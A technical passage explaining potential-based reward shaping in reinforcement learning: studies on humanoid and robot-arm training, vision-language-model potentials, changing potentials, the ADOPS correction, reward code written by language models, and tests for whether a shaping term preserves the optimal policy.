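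They also tried a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. Moving back and forth between two squares earns about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, more than reaching the goal can earn.

### Potential-based rewards on robots

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping for a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to how they were scaled and therefore easier to tune.

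The theory explains part of this result. Scaling a potential by any amount leaves the best policy the same, whereas doubling an ordinary bonus can change it, as the gripper's bonus for moving right does once it exceeds 1.11. But scaling a potential also scales the first guess it gives the learner. The invariance theorem doesn't limit how much this affects a neural network with a fixed training budget, so the robustness Jeon and colleagues found is an empirical result.

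Tan and colleagues used shaping to train real robot arms, with the progress estimate from their Robo-Dopamine model as the potential. They trained the model on about 3,400 hours of video and adapted it to each new task with one demonstration. The added term, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), has the potential form. However, the task reward also depends on the progress estimate, since the robot gets a reward of 1 for completion when estimated progress reaches 0.95. Shaping preserves the best policy for this learned task reward, which may not be the best policy for the real task. If the model scores a half-inserted peg as complete, the robot can learn to stop there. In a test on 180 recorded attempts, the model misclassified the outcome of 13.

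On eight real tasks, robots trained this way succeeded in 95.2% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for a baseline with only a completion reward. The baseline also used a different training method, so the reward accounts for an unknown part of the gap. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%. The main benefit there was faster training, which took 395 attempts instead of 560 to reach 80% of the final success rate.

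The best evidence for the potential-based form of shaping comes from a comparison within the same system. When Tan and colleagues replaced the shaping term with the plain increase in progress, success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots stopped when the task was nearly finished, as in the earlier peg example.

### Potentials from vision-language models

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, keep the task reward separate from the learned potential. They show a vision-language model two camera images and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. A network learns from these answers to score images. The potential is this score, squashed to between 0 and 1 and then multiplied by 0.9. Terminal states have a potential of zero, and the factor of 0.9 keeps all other potentials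 below the goal reward of 1, so reaching the goal always earns a positive reward.

This shaping is also potential-based, and the task reward comes from the simulator, so wrong answers can slow down training but can't change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko could therefore use small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers were often wrong. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven simulated manipulation tasks, where always choosing the image in the same position would score 49.5%. In the four Meta-World tasks, the model chose the second image in more than 80% of pairs, regardless of which image was placed second.

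Shaping still led to faster learning than the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the answers were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task, it also outperformed a dense reward written by people, even though only 59% of the answers were correct. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly to the task reward instead of using it as a potential, training did worse on three of the five tasks they compared in detail.

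In another experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When every answer was wrong, the arm still learned to open a door, and it learned better than with the sparse reward alone, even though such a potential rewards moving away from the goal. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the information in the answers, and they suggest that shaping may make the arm explore more. They tested only in simulation, with five runs per task in the main comparison.

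### When the potential changes during training

Müller and Kudenko's potential keeps changing, because the scoring network learns while the robot trains. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this does not affect the best policy if the shaping term uses the potential at the time of each visit:

F = γΦ(s', t + 1) − Φ(s, t)

The sum then telescopes as before. But if the potential changes between two steps and the code uses only the new potential to compute the second step's shaping reward, the terms no longer cancel.

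A replay buffer, which stores old transitions for reuse in training, can make this worse. Suppose the gripper's potential changes from (0, 5, 10) to (0, 0, 10), but the buffer still contains a shaped reward of 4.5 for moving from position 0 to position 1, calculated with the old potential. All other rewards use the new one, so moving back has a shaped reward of 0. Going back and forth between the two positions is then worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81) = 23.7, while going to position 2 and staying there is worth only 13.5. A learner trained on this buffer would never settle at the goal.

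Müller and Kudenko prevent this by recalculating all the rewards in the buffer after each update. However, the value estimates still reflect the old potential until the learner corrects them, so a changing potential is no longer equivalent to choosing starting values, and frequent updates may slow learning. Bahrpeyma also lists reward normalisation among the parts of modern training that can affect the guarantee. Dividing all rewards by the same number is harmless, but if the number changes between two steps, the potentials do not cancel exactly.

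### Bonuses that depend on the action

Some useful bonuses can't be written in the potential-based form. Curiosity bonuses, for example, reward a robot for reaching unfamiliar states, and the total bonus it collects depends on its actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps such a bonus but corrects it whenever it would change which actions are best.

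Their method, ADOPS, estimates values separately for the task reward and the bonus. Let V and Q be the task values of the current state and of the chosen action under the current policy, let V_b be the value of future bonuses, and let F be the bonus for this step. The method computes

Ω = V − Q + V_b(s) − γV_b(s') − F

If the action is worse than the current policy by the task reward (Q < V) and Ω is zero or negative, ADOPS adds Ω to the bonus and subtracts a tiny amount, so that the action is still worse once the bonus is counted. If the action is at least as good as the current policy and Ω is positive, ADOPS adds Ω. In all other cases, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

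For example, suppose the gripper gets its bonus of 2 for moving right, and its current policy goes to position 2 and stays there. Under the task reward, staying at position 2 is worth 10 and moving left is worth 9. But moving left lets the gripper earn the bonus again on the way back, which adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and brings the total to 10.8. The correction is Ω = 10 − 9 + 0 − 1.8 − 0 = −0.8, which lowers the total for moving left to just under 10, so staying is best again. The gripper keeps the bonuses from its first trip to the goal.

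The proof assumes exact values and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Neither assumption holds reliably for a neural network with a limited training budget, and value estimates are especially poor early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases in the correction.

Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that agents need a curiosity bonus to find them. The phased version of ADOPS scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038), while earlier methods that preserve the optimum scored lower. Agents trained with one of these earlier methods never earned any points, because it subtracts all the bonuses in the last step of a run and has to scale up the deduction to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, the deduction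 after 1,000 steps is about 23,000 times the discounted total of the bonuses. The best policy is unchanged, but no network can learn from such a reward. Forbes and colleagues did not test ADOPS on a robot.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as program code from a description of the task. Wang, Tang and colleagues explain in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) that this code does not have to follow the potential form. It typically adds bonuses for subgoals or penalties for standing still, without the discount correction, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. For example, a bonus for picking up a key usually comes without a matching penalty for dropping it. Giving the bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which policy is best.

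In one of their tasks, DoorKey, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of runs. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of such steps has a discounted return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair such rewards by running a short training test and sending the results back to the language model, along with warnings about common mistakes. On the larger version of DoorKey, the agent succeeded in 2% of runs without shaping, 58% with the first generated reward and 98% after up to three rounds of repair. In a task where the agent must get past a strip of lava, the corresponding success rates were 64%, 38% and 54%, so even the repaired reward appeared to hurt performance.

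The gains from repair are also less certain than they look, because the first prompt contained less guidance than the later ones. Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same guidance and compared them using three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

One of their warnings appears when the shaped reward is high but the success rate is low. This detects failed training, but not whether the reward has the potential form, since the looping agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with a valid potential would have triggered it too. An engineer who wants the guarantee can ask the language model to write only Φ, and have fixed code calculate γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and set the potential to zero at terminal states.

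### A test for the potential form

An engineer can test an existing shaping term F by looking at what it pays when the state does not change. If F is potential-based, standing still earns (γ − 1)Φ(s), so the potential must be

Φ(s) = −F(s, a, s) / (1 − γ)

The engineer calculates Φ from this formula, using the training discount γ, and checks whether F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for all other moves. If F is available as code, the engineer can enter the same state for both s and s', even if the real robot can't stand still.

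For the shaping term in the first table, standing still earns 0, −0.5 and −1 at the three positions. This gives Φ = (0, 5, 10), and the values for the other moves match it. With the bonus of 2 for moving right, standing still earns 0 at every position. Φ would then have to be zero everywhere and no move would earn anything, so the bonus isn't potential-based. The plain increase in progress fails for the same reason. In general, when γ is below 1, a term that is zero when the state stays the same but nonzero when it changes can't be potential-based. Most subgoal bonuses are of this kind.

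If only recorded runs are available, the engineer can check the added reward on loops that return to their starting state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) over a loop of L steps from state s. The discounted sum of the added reward, divided by 1 − γᴸ, must therefore equal −Φ(s) for every loop from that state. On the slide, staying at position 2 for one step gives −1/0.1 = −10, and stepping left and back gives −1.9/0.19 = −10. With the bonus for moving right, the same loops give 0 and 9.5, so that bonus is not potential-based shaping.

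A learned term will rarely be exactly potential-based. The engineer can fit a potential to the term and examine the remainder, which acts as an ordinary reward. If runs never end and the remainder always lies within a range of width w, the remainder can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most w/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal with the added term therefore has at most that much regret under the original reward. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001, the regret can be up to 0.1.
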